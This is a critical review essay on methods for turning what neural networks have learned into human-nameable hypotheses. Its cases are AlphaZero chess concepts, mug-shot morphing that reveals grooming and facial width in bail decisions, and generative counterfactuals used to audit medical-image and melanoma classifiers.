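Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and worsened on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so this pattern of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would then be at most about 2.8 standard errors, which is still encouraging but much less certain.

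The improvement also doesn't show that the grandmasters learned the specific concepts. After seeing a dozen surprising moves by AlphaZero, they may have started to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think it less likely with players who routinely search for such ideas. The researchers could have settled this with a comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions before attempting the same final puzzles. They ran a similar comparison with the earlier checkpoints, but not with the grandmasters. The checkpoints learned more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones. Schut and colleagues describe the human study as a proof of concept.

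The scoring may also have missed some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final puzzles but chose another. These answers counted as wrong, although the player may have understood the idea and disagreed with it.

Kramnik had to explain correctly how the network had changed. The four grandmasters instead had to find good moves, and the test was whether their play had moved closer to AlphaZero's. A player can learn to find such moves without being able to say what they have in common.

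Schut and colleagues tried to put some of the concepts into words. They describe one as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. A label like this is a candidate explanation, which the researchers could test by giving the description alone to grandmasters who haven't seen the puzzles. If it captures the concept, those grandmasters should find AlphaZero's moves more often than grandmasters given a description of a different concept.

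## People name what a network sees in mug shots

Schut and colleagues could teach grandmasters from AlphaZero's moves but found it hard to put the concepts behind those moves into words. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) developed a procedure for describing what a network has learned and testing the descriptions. They trained a network to predict from a defendant's mug shot whether a judge would jail the defendant until trial. They then paid online workers with no particular expertise to say what in the face raised or lowered the prediction, and tested the answers on thousands of real cases.

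### A prediction about judges

In the United States, a judge usually decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. Ludwig and Mullainathan used data on about 51,000 arrests from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges detained roughly 23% of defendants.

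The network learned to predict what the judge did, so a high score means that judges tend to jail people who look like this, not that such people are dangerous. This difference is easy to miss, even for careful readers. Chicago Booth's *What's the Next Big Question in the Social Sciences?*, an article from Mullainathan's own business school, says that participants in the study had to pick the "higher-risk defendant", when they had to pick the one with the higher predicted chance of detention.

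In random pairs of one detained and one released defendant, the network gave the detained one the higher score 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that also had the charge, criminal record, age and gender reached 78%. By this measure, the face alone provides (62.5 − 50) / (78 − 50), or about 45%, of the improvement over guessing. By another common measure, it provides 27%. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest scores 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

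Judges might be using the face as a sign of real risk. Among released defendants, higher scores went with more rearrests, although police may react to faces too. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore compared the sizes of the relationships. A one-unit rise in a defendant's estimated risk of rearrest went with a rise of 0.61 in the detention rate, and a one-unit rise in the network's score with a rise of 0.70. If judges used the face only as a sign of risk, a one-unit rise in the score should go with a rise of 0.70/0.61, or about 1.14, in the rearrest rate. Among released defendants, the actual rise was 0.61. The average for all defendants could reach 1.14 only if the relationship were nearly five times as strong among those in jail, for whom rearrest can't be observed. The researchers tentatively conclude that the judges are making errors, but the rest of their procedure doesn't depend on this.

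They also checked whether factors psychologists already knew about could explain the network's scores. Gender, age, race, skin tone, ratings of attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness, and people's own guesses about whom a judge would jail together explained only 22% of the variation in the scores, and gender explained most of that. The scores still predicted the judges' decisions nearly as well after the researchers controlled for all these factors, so the scores also reflected something that had not yet been named.

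### Morphing a face

A heatmap was little help in naming what the network saw. When the researchers made one for a network that estimated age, it highlighted almost the whole face, because age shows almost everywhere. Pairs of real mug shots, one with a high score and one with a low score, are also hard to interpret because the faces differ in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with the score.

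Ludwig and Mullainathan instead made counterfactual pairs by morphing, which means changing a face in small steps so that its score rises or falls. If a program changes whichever pixels affect the score most, the picture soon stops looking like a face. To prevent this, the researchers trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real mug shots. As both improve, the generated pictures become more realistic. The generator makes each picture from a list of numbers, so the morphing program changes those numbers, rather than the pixels, in the direction that most raises or lowers the score. In one example, a white man's predicted detention rate is 13% at one end of the sequence and 41% at the other.

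As a positive control, the researchers first tested the method on age. Participants saw pairs of faces that differed in predicted age, but were told only that one face had more of some hidden feature. After ten practice pairs, they picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. This was not a demanding test, because age is much easier to recognise than whatever influences a judge.

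### From a name to a measurement

In the main study, 54 people each saw 50 pairs of faces morphed to change the predicted detention rate and guessed which face in each pair had the higher rate. They learned after each guess whether they were right, and earned money for correct answers. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time. Another group, who saw pairs of real mug shots and guessed which defendant the judge had jailed, were right only 51.4% of the time, even with feedback.

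The participants then described the differences they had noticed, in words such as "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy". Three research assistants who didn't know the study's findings separately sorted the descriptions into categories. A description counted towards a category if at least two of them put it there. Nearly 40% of participants mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

To test this candidate explanation, a separate group of 343 people rated about 32,900 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. As the explanation implied, the network predicted lower detention rates for better-groomed defendants. The predicted rate was 1.7 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in grooming, or about one point on the scale.

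The raters often disagreed with each other. Two people's ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14, so a single rating says very little. Averaging helps a good deal. The mug shots in the main analysis had about 10.8 ratings each, and by the standard formula for combining ratings (the Spearman-Brown formula) the reliability of such an average is

(10.8 × 0.14) / (1 + 9.8 × 0.14) ≈ 0.64

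where 1 would mean no random disagreement at all. The remaining noise probably makes the link between grooming and the scores look weaker than it is. But the low correlation also suggests that "well-groomed" means different things to different people.

### A second feature

Grooming explained only a small part of the scores, so the researchers repeated the procedure with grooming held constant. If they had done this by estimating the grooming of each morphed face and rejecting any step that changed it, errors in the estimates would have accumulated over the hundreds of steps in a morph. The errors would also have tended to go in one direction, because grooming and detention are correlated.

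The researchers retrained the network instead. They matched each detained defendant with a released one who had a similar grooming rating, so that grooming could no longer help predict the judge's decision. They also matched for skin tone, which was correlated with grooming. Some pairs of new morphs still differed slightly in grooming and perhaps in age. When 52 new participants described the morphs, about 22% of the comments mentioned a wider, rounder or puffier face, which the researchers call "heavy-faced". Another round of ratings confirmed that heavier-faced defendants had lower scores.

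Both features also predicted judges' actual decisions. The second and third rows of this table show how much the detention rate fell for each one-standard-deviation increase in the feature.

| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| How often it came up | Nearly 40% of participants | About 22% of comments |
| Fall in actual detention rate | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| The same, after allowing for known factors and the other feature | 1.0 point | 2.6 points |
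| Difference between bottom and top quarters | 5.5 points | 7 points |

Judges jailed the least groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points more often than the best groomed quarter, and the least heavy-faced quarter 7 points more often than the heaviest-faced. Both raw gaps are larger than the gap between defendants arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. When the researchers controlled for demographics, the psychological ratings and people's guesses, the link with heavy faces hardly changed, but the link with grooming fell by half and was only borderline statistically significant. Perhaps judges respond to an impression of competence that grooming helps to create, in which case controlling for competence removes part of grooming's effect. Or grooming may matter less than the raw figures suggest.

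People named heavy faces less often than grooming, but heavy faces better predicted both the network's scores and the judges' decisions. The first round favoured whatever people noticed most easily, as a vote in an expert panel would. The 60% of the first group who didn't name grooming suggested other features, and one of those might have been more important.

Together, the two new features and all the known ones accounted for only 27% of the variation in the network's scores. Some of the rest is probably noise, but people may not yet have named much of what the network relies on.

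Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside 19,009 cases until the journal had accepted the article, to guard against findings that arise from analysing the same data repeatedly. They divided the cases by person rather than by arrest, and set aside all cases from the last six months of the data. The main analyses gave similar results on the set-aside cases. This makes it unlikely that the two features arose by chance in one sample, though all the cases come from a single county.

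### The Rorschach problem

Ludwig and Mullainathan worried that researchers who looked at their own morphs would treat them like the inkblots in a Rorschach test, where people's descriptions supposedly reveal more about them than about the ink. An imaginative economist might come up with a good hypothesis while looking at the faces, but nobody could tell whether the morphs had contributed to it.

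Using independent namers keeps the researchers' expectations out of this step, and the level of agreement shows whether the result depends on one unusually perceptive person. The result also doesn't seem to depend on a few striking pictures. Each participant saw 50 pairs from a pool of 100. Among people who saw mostly different pairs from someone who named grooming, 31% named it too, compared with 35% overall.

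But strangers can project the same idea onto the pictures. Many people probably believe that judges are harder on defendants who look scruffy, and they might have written "grooming" whatever the pictures showed. The age experiment gives some reassurance, because its participants described what had really changed. However, they didn't know the task was about age, while participants in the main study knew theirs was about detention and could draw on their ideas about judges.

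The separate raters provide a stronger check. They judged grooming one photograph at a time, and their ratings would not have correlated with the network's scores if the namers had only imagined the pattern. It helps to keep the two groups separate, because someone who has just decided that grooming matters may rate a face as scruffy for resembling the high-scoring ones.

A popular belief can still be correct. The ratings show that grooming is associated with the scores, but not that people learned this from the morphs. The origin of a hypothesis matters little to someone who only wants one to test, but it matters more for the claim that morphing is a good way to find hypotheses. The researchers could test that claim by training another network on the same photographs with the judges' decisions shuffled, then showing its morphs to new participants with the same instructions. If 40% of them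 also named grooming, the original morphs would explain little of the first result.

Morphs can also change several things at once. A face that becomes less likely to lead to detention might lose its beard, get lighter skin and grow wider, and a participant will mention whichever change is most obvious. Many of the words for grooming concern facial hair, so the network might be responding to beards rather than to tidiness in general. Separate ratings for beards, hair and clothing would help to show which. Features that the generator can't produce will never appear in a morph, however much they affect the score.

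The most direct test of the claim about the network would be to alter only a face's grooming and see whether the score changes. The researchers could make such faces, since they used them in an experiment on people. The test would be imperfect because their program's estimates of grooming were off by an average of 0.63 points on the nine-point scale, so the morphed faces could differ in other ways too.

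### Whether judges react to the face

A hypothesis that correctly describes how the network predicts detention can still be wrong about how judges decide. If badly groomed defendants were more likely to go to jail for some other reason, the network would use grooming to predict detention even if judges never noticed it.

Ludwig and Mullainathan looked for such reasons. They controlled for drug arrests, and had people rate the mug shots for signs of poor mental health and low social status, and for baby-faced features, which earlier research had linked to leniency. Both new features still predicted the judges' decisions. The ratings are fairly weak controls, because a stranger's guess at someone's income from a photograph is a poor substitute for knowing it.

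Defendants' wealth is a particular concern because of how the study defined detention. It counted defendants as released if they went free without paying or posted cash bail within three days. The detained group therefore includes people whom a judge was willing to release but who couldn't raise the money in time. If poorer defendants also tend to look less well-groomed, grooming would predict detention even if judges ignored appearance.

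The researchers also ran an experiment in which online participants played the judge and chose which of two defendants to detain. Each defendant had a generated face, morphed at random to look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced, and a randomly assigned charge and criminal record. Participants more often detained defendants with worse records, which suggests that they took the task seriously. They also more often detained defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. Looking less well-groomed had about the same effect as a rise of four percentile points in predicted risk of rearrest, and looking less heavy-faced had about the same effect as a rise of six.

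Random assignment rules out a worse record or less money as an explanation for these choices, although the morphs may have altered something else in the face. The experiment makes it more plausible that appearance affects judges. But people choosing between two pictures online don't hear a case or bear responsibility for the result, so the effect in court could be much smaller or absent. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that they have not established causation and that doing so would take a field experiment. They suggest varying the size of the screen on which a judge sees a defendant who appears by video, or improving some defendants' grooming before the hearing.

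### When the namers should be experts

The study used experts differently, to find out whether people who work in the courts already knew about the two features. The researchers asked 15 staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide whom to detain. The staff talked about criminal records, judges' misunderstandings of the law and judges' failure to appreciate defendants' social circumstances, but mentioned no aspect of appearance except race.

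The staff then looked at pairs of real mug shots and guessed which defendant the judge had jailed. Afterwards, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. Their 360 guesses predicted the judges' decisions about as well as the network did. Combining the guesses with the network's scores worked roughly twice as well as using either alone, so the two seem to reflect largely different information. Both estimates are imprecise. After allowing for other known factors, defendants the staff guessed had been jailed were 29 percentage points more likely to have been jailed, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 60.

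Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude that the hypotheses are new even to practitioners. This seems fair for heavy faces, at least in these two offices, but it is too strong for grooming, which some of the staff mentioned. Also, answers from 15 people who work for the defence can't show what judges or prosecutors notice.

The practitioners never saw the morphs, so the study doesn't show whether they would have named the differences better or worse than lay people. Lay people were probably good enough here because they have looked at faces all their lives, and ordinary language has plenty of words for describing faces. They are also cheap enough to recruit in large numbers, which makes it possible to measure their agreement, and they don't have a professional theory of how judges behave.

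Experts become necessary when an outsider can't see the difference or has no word for it. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention a network, described by Pierson and colleagues in 2021, that predicted knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians could. Pierson's team couldn't tell which defects the network was using. An online worker comparing two morphed knee X-rays might say that one is whiter in the middle, while a radiologist could say which structure had changed and what usually causes it. Even the radiologist could fail if medicine has no concept for the defect, and Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their procedure can't produce ideas that people don't yet understand.

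Experts can also suggest confounders after the features have been named. A public defender would know that some defendants stay in jail because they can't pay bail. For many studies, it may therefore be best to have lay people name what they can and then ask experts to look for confounders. If it isn't clear which group would name features better, a researcher can show both the same morphs and compare how many of each group's suggestions the ratings support.

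## Doctors examine medical-image classifiers

Usually only a specialist can name what has changed in a medical image, but a specialist may also see a medical reason where there is none. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) showed altered images to panels of clinicians, engineers and social scientists, so that the discussion would also cover who was in the images and how hospitals took them.

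The team trained classifiers, networks that sort images into categories, for eight tasks. Some predicted cataracts, poorly controlled blood sugar and low haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) from photographs of the outside of the eye. Others predicted high blood pressure, smoking and sex from photographs of the retina, or used chest X-rays to predict whether the image was abnormal and whether the patient was Black. The cataract task served as a positive control because doctors can see cataracts in photographs, whereas they are not trained to read blood sugar from the outside of the eye.

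### From a classifier to a list of changes

The first of the method's four stages is to train a classifier accurate enough to be worth explaining. Lang and colleagues aimed for a score of about 0.8 on the measure used in the mug-shot study, which means ranking 80% of random pairs correctly. The classifiers for blood sugar and smoking reached only 0.70 and 0.71. The method can still show which features these two classifiers respond to, but those features may reveal little about the patient.

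In the second stage, the researchers train StylEx, an image generator guided by the classifier. One part of StylEx turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another part rebuilds the picture from them. Training reduces this total:

penalty = how fake the copy looks + 0.1 × (difference between copy and original) + 0.1 × (difference between the classifier's outputs for the two)

The last term ties the generator to the classifier. An ordinary generator could leave out a faint sign of disease because the copy would look fine without it, but this term penalizes StylEx if the omission changes the classifier's output.

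The third stage selects attributes, which are single numbers in the generator that change the classifier's output. The generator has 5,952 numbers, and the program discards the first 2,048 because they tend to produce coarse, unrealistic changes. It raises and lowers each of the others by four standard deviations in 1,000 pictures and counts how often the classifier's output moves by more than 0.15, for example from 0.30 to 0.46. To be selected, a number must do this in about 10% of the pictures in both groups, or 20% in one, and its effect must go in a consistent direction. The researchers adjusted these percentages for each classifier to leave about ten attributes, so the length of the list does not measure how many features the classifier depends on.

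In the fourth stage, people look at the altered pictures. There wasn't time to discuss every attribute, so one expert in each field chose those that were clear, not repetitive and physiologically plausible. Choosing by plausibility is risky because it can exclude attributes that make no medical sense but that the classifier relies on, and a hospital would want to know about those.

### What the panels discussed

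The chest X-ray panel had seven members and the eye-image panel had eight. Each had one or two clinicians, two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists who studied social influences on health, a specialist in how people use computers, and a scientist with experience across medical fields. At least six panellists also co-authored the study, including two who had developed the models.

The panellists practised on a classifier for cats and dogs, then saw each medical attribute in five animated pictures, along with the change in the prediction. The clinicians wrote the first notes, which the social scientists could read before adding their own. Everyone then reviewed all the notes alone before the group met. This order helped people who couldn't read an X-ray, but the clinicians' first description could also influence everyone else's.

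The clinicians described what had changed in the image, and the whole panel then discussed why the change might help the classifier. Written prompts covered possible reasons at four levels: society and policy, the community, the hospital, and the individual patient. Some prompts concerned the layout of hospital rooms and the use of the imaging equipment. In one case, the classifier was more likely to predict that a patient was Black when the bones stood out more clearly. The medical expert suggested a difference in bone density, and the social scientists added that nutrition and environment also affect bone density.

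| Prediction | Change that raised it | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes reaching towards the centre of the lens | Known sign |
| High blood pressure | Narrower arteries in the retina | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Confounder: sex and age affect both make-up and haemoglobin |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | A change in exposure | Possible confounder: hospitals use portable machines for sicker patients |
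| Poorly controlled blood sugar | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possible new sign, perhaps of disease in the eyelid's oil glands |
| Male sex | More visible blood vessels behind the retina | Unexplained, and the opposite of what earlier research suggested |

The known signs show that the procedure can find real features, but not how often the panel was right about the unfamiliar ones.

The explanation for the eyeliner has some support, because the same classifier predicted sex, and thicker eyeliner made it more likely to predict that the patient was female. The panel suggested running the classifier on one sex at a time, but if it has already learned to respond to eyeliner, it would still do so in photographs of women. A better test would be to retrain it on women alone, or to check whether women who wear more eyeliner have lower haemoglobin.

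The X-ray finding must be clarified before anyone can test it. Lang and colleagues write in their abstract and discussion that underexposed images raised the prediction of an abnormality, but according to their results and the panel's notes, overexposed, darker images did.

Knowledge of the dataset sometimes mattered more than medical knowledge. One attribute was a pale ring around the cornea that becomes more common with age. Before they knew the direction of the effect, the medical experts expected a thicker ring to go with worse blood sugar, but a thicker ring lowered the prediction. Researchers who knew the data pointed out that the photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remain tend to be healthier. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease by age fitted this explanation. If the experts had known the direction from the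 start, they might well have found a medical reason for it.

The panel also expected high collarbones to raise the prediction that a patient was Black, but they lowered it. The panel's reasoning was that collarbones look higher on X-rays from portable machines, which hospitals use at the bedside, and that Black patients in the United States are in hospital more often. In this dataset, however, 75.9% of the images of white patients showed the view that portable machines produce, compared with 68.9% of the images of Black patients. This difference is consistent with the lowered prediction, but it is too small to explain much of the accuracy of a classifier with a score of 0.96.

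The panel produced a list of hypotheses for later research. Lang and colleagues compared them with the medical literature and made a few checks of the datasets, but did not test them further, and they say their method can't establish causes. In some cases the experts couldn't describe the change at all.

The eyelid finding combines two claims that still need testing. The first is that the classifier responds to a pale eyelid edge, and the second is that high blood sugar is associated with gland disease that makes the edge pale. The panel cited evidence that this disease is more common in people with diabetes. But everyone in the dataset had diabetes, so for the explanation to hold, the disease would also have to be more common or more severe in those with higher blood sugar.

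### Two dermatologists and five classifiers

The panels reached their descriptions together, so nobody knows how consistently different people would have named the same changes. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead had two dermatologists work separately, without knowing which classifier had produced which pictures. The study covered five classifiers, including two from smartphone apps, used to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it.

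For each classifier, a generator made two versions of a skin image, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. The two versions could differ in many ways, whereas StylEx changes one attribute at a time. The researchers used 92 ordinary photographs and 100 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, which gave 960 pairs across five classifiers. They kept an image only if its altered versions changed the output of all five classifiers and neither dermatologist rejected any of them for visible flaws.

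The dermatologists, who were also authors, each had six years' experience. For every pair, shown in random order, they said which version looked more like melanoma, what differed and in which direction. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team grouped these descriptions into a list of attributes, which the dermatologists used for the remaining pairs and could add to. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would take one person roughly 24 hours.

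Each attribute's score was the percentage of pairs in which a dermatologist recorded it, averaged over the two dermatologists, who did not have to agree. An attribute that one recorded in 40% of pairs and the other never recorded would score 20%, the same as one that both recorded in the same 20% of pairs. The kappa values in the main results measure how well each dermatologist agreed with the classifier on which version looked more malignant, not whether the two dermatologists saw the same changes.

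The dermatologists recorded darker pigmentation of the lesion in most pairs, and it was the most common difference for every classifier. It usually made a malignant prediction more likely, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm, which was trained only on ordinary photographs, when it received images from a dermatoscope. Differences in the background also mattered. More prominent skin grooves there were associated with benign predictions from two classifiers, and a pinker background made some classifiers more likely to predict "benign" and others more likely to predict "malignant".

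DeGrave and colleagues tested only one of these findings, colour balance, by experiment. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images in their collection by a fixed amount and measured the change in predictions. Making the images pinker weakened the melanoma predictions of DeepDerm, a copy of a well-known academic classifier, and strengthened those of the app Scanoma, as the dermatologists' readings had implied. The test did not use a generator. Because it changed the colour of the whole picture, its result supports the idea that the pink backgrounds reflected lighting or camera settings.

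They did not run such an experiment for pigmentation or skin texture, because existing tools couldn't reliably change most features of a lesion or its surroundings without affecting others. The evidence that classifiers respond to skin grooves therefore comes only from the generated pairs and the dermatologists' descriptions of them. The success of the colour experiment makes the other findings more credible, but colour is the easiest feature to change without affecting others.

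One of the more worrying findings is that, in the ordinary photographs, darker background skin was associated with malignant predictions from all five classifiers. DeGrave and colleagues point out that the generator may mix skin tone with lighting, so we can't tell from its pictures which of them matters. A developer would need to know, because only a lighting problem could be fixed by photographing patients in a brighter room.

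As with the mug shots, how often people notice a change doesn't measure its importance. The DREAM framework (2024) estimates how much each identified signal contributes to a classifier's performance. Researchers balance the data so that the signal is equally common in both groups, then measure how far performance falls. For the haemoglobin classifier, they could match people with low and normal haemoglobin for eyeliner. Eyeliner would be a minor problem if the score fell from 0.79 to 0.77, but a serious one if it fell to 0.60.

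Such an estimate needs a measurement of the signal in every picture, which neither expert study had. Balancing one signal can also balance others that accompany it. For example, matching for eyeliner would make the two groups more alike in sex, so part of the loss could come from balancing other signs of sex in the face.

### Classifiers with a known answer

Nobody knows which features the five skin classifiers use, so the dermatologists' readings cannot be checked against a correct answer. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) created a known answer by training control classifiers to detect a single chosen feature. An audit, meaning a procedure for finding out what a classifier uses, should then identify that feature.

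Their audit used a generator with seven controls, which they call knobs, one for each sign on a checklist that doctors use for melanoma. Turning a knob from 0 to 1 should add its sign to a picture, and the researchers measured how much this changed the classifier's output. No dermatologist took part in this procedure, and the labels used to train the generator came from another network.

The first attempt failed by the team's own rule. They had trained one control classifier on the quarter of images with the most "blue-whitish veil", a hazy patch over a lesion, and the quarter with the least. Because hardly any images show a veil, the two quarters differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but they differed by 1.22 in visible blood vessels. The audit reported a larger effect for blood vessels than for veil. It may well have been right about what the classifier had learned, in which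 case the team's expected answer, veil, was wrong.

The team then built better controls by pairing images that differed in one sign but were similar in the other six. They did this for four signs: the network of pigment lines in a lesion, blood vessels, pigmentation, and regression (where part of a lesion has faded). Each sign had four control classifiers.

| Method | Controls for which it found the right sign |
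|---|---|
| Turning the generator's knobs | 16 of 16 |
| Concept vectors, the team's version | 11 of 16 |
| Concept vectors, standard software with default settings | 0 of 3 |
| Statistical model fitted to real images | 16 of 16 |

A concept vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that separates images with a sign from images without it. The method checks whether moving the activity in that direction raises the classifier's output. The statistical model in the last row relates the classifier's output on real images to the signs they contain. Pairing the images had removed most of the correlations between signs that usually distort such a model's results, which makes its perfect result less impressive.

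Rahman and colleagues repeated the knob test with controls labelled by a second network, and the test found the right sign in all 12. They left out regression because there were too few suitable pairs. The two labelling networks were trained on the same images, so they could share some errors.

The researchers also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, so these classifiers could learn nothing about melanoma. The knobs still produced "significant" positive effects in 13% of the tests on them. Eleven of the 18 responded more to the pigmentation knob than to any other, though usually weakly. An audit that only ranks signs can therefore put pigmentation first even for a classifier that has learned nothing about melanoma.

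Turning up the generator's pigmentation control raised the output of all 15 real melanoma classifiers trained on one collection of images, with five random seeds for each of three types of network. The average rise was 3.12 on the log-odds scale, enough to take a predicted probability of 5% to about 54%. Increasing pigmentation also raised the output of all six classifiers trained on a second collection. After adjustment for how widely each classifier's outputs vary, the response was about four times as large as in classifiers trained on shuffled labels. The effect of regression did not replicate in the second collection, where it was clear in only one of the six classifiers. All these tests used the same generator, so an error in how it represents pigmentation would affect the results for both collections.

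This supports the dermatologists' main finding only in a general way, because Rahman and colleagues tested different classifiers and used "pigmentation" to mean irregular blotches, whereas the dermatologists recorded darker lesions. Rahman and colleagues also found that changing colour alone changed the classifiers' outputs, as in the earlier experiment. Their seven signs did not include skin texture, so the finding about texture gains no further support.

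If the dermatologists had also seen pairs made for a classifier trained on shuffled labels, they might have recorded darker pigmentation in many of those too. Pigmentation is the most conspicuous feature of most of these lesions, and it may be easy for a generator to change. Including such pairs, along with some from a classifier trained on one known feature, would have shown how often the dermatologists identify a feature the classifier uses and how often they report pigmentation regardless.

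### What the generator adds

A generated picture depends on both the classifier and the generator, so an expert may describe something that only the generator has learned. If the smokers' eye photographs in the training data were mostly taken with one camera at one level of brightness, a generator used to produce a "smoker" image could change the brightness along with the blood vessels. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, make this criticism of the type of generator used in both expert studies, saying that its internal numbers mix patient features with camera type, image quality and lighting. They also cite an earlier study of a classifier for retinal swelling, in which signs of the disease appeared in the generated images before the classifier changed its decision. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because a classifier's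 score can rise a good deal before it crosses the threshold for a new decision.

Ilanchezian and colleagues instead used a diffusion model, which makes a picture by gradually removing noise. Eye specialists and AI researchers couldn't distinguish its retinal photographs from real ones, but they identified its cross-sectional scans as generated more often than chance. An ordinary classifier gave the diffusion model too little guidance to produce clear signs of disease, so the team combined it with a second classifier trained to resist small disturbances. Some of what a viewer sees may come from the second classifier, so even a realistic picture may misrepresent the first.

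Lang and colleagues partly answer the objection. They change one number at a time, so a striking change is less likely to hide a subtle one, and they keep only numbers that affect the classifier's output. Something in the altered picture therefore probably matters to the classifier, but it may not be the visible change, because one number can alter several things.

DeGrave and colleagues adapted an earlier method in which the generator could score better by making a picture resemble typical images with a given prediction, even in ways that didn't affect the classifier. They removed that incentive. They also compared a generated benign version of each image with a generated malignant one, so that any flaw the generator adds to every picture cancels out. When they retrained a generator, the same attributes differed between the two versions.

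The researchers conclude that every attribute that differs within a pair matters to the classifier, which seems too strong. Comparing two generated versions doesn't remove changes that the generator makes only in the malignant direction, and retrained generators can share a bias from the same images. The researchers also reduced the weight on keeping an altered image close to the original, from 100 in the earlier method to 3, because the changes were otherwise too hard to see. This leaves more room for changes that the classifier doesn't need.

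The melanoma controls provide the best measurement of the problem so far. Turning up the pigmentation control raised measured veil by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation by only 3.2, but Rahman and colleagues estimate that veil accounted for 3% to 18% of the effect on the melanoma classifiers. In 31 image sequences where pigmentation rose more than any other sign, the classifiers' outputs still went up. However, all the measured changes together explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the outputs, so much of what the classifiers responded to remains unidentified.

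Using real images avoids the need for a generator, but signs that occur together are again hard to separate. Rahman and colleagues related the melanoma classifiers' outputs to the signs in real images. Blood vessels had the strongest association with the outputs, and regression had a negative association. The knobs had shown little effect for blood vessels and a positive effect for regression. Further analysis suggested that the blood-vessel knob had also weakened other signs, which hid part of its effect. The conflicting results for regression remain unexplained.

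Researchers could test some of the experts' hypotheses without a generator. They could lighten and darken real chest X-rays to see which way the abnormality classifier's output changes, much as the skin study did with colour. They could also photograph the same volunteers with and without eyeliner to see whether it affects the haemoglobin classifier's output.
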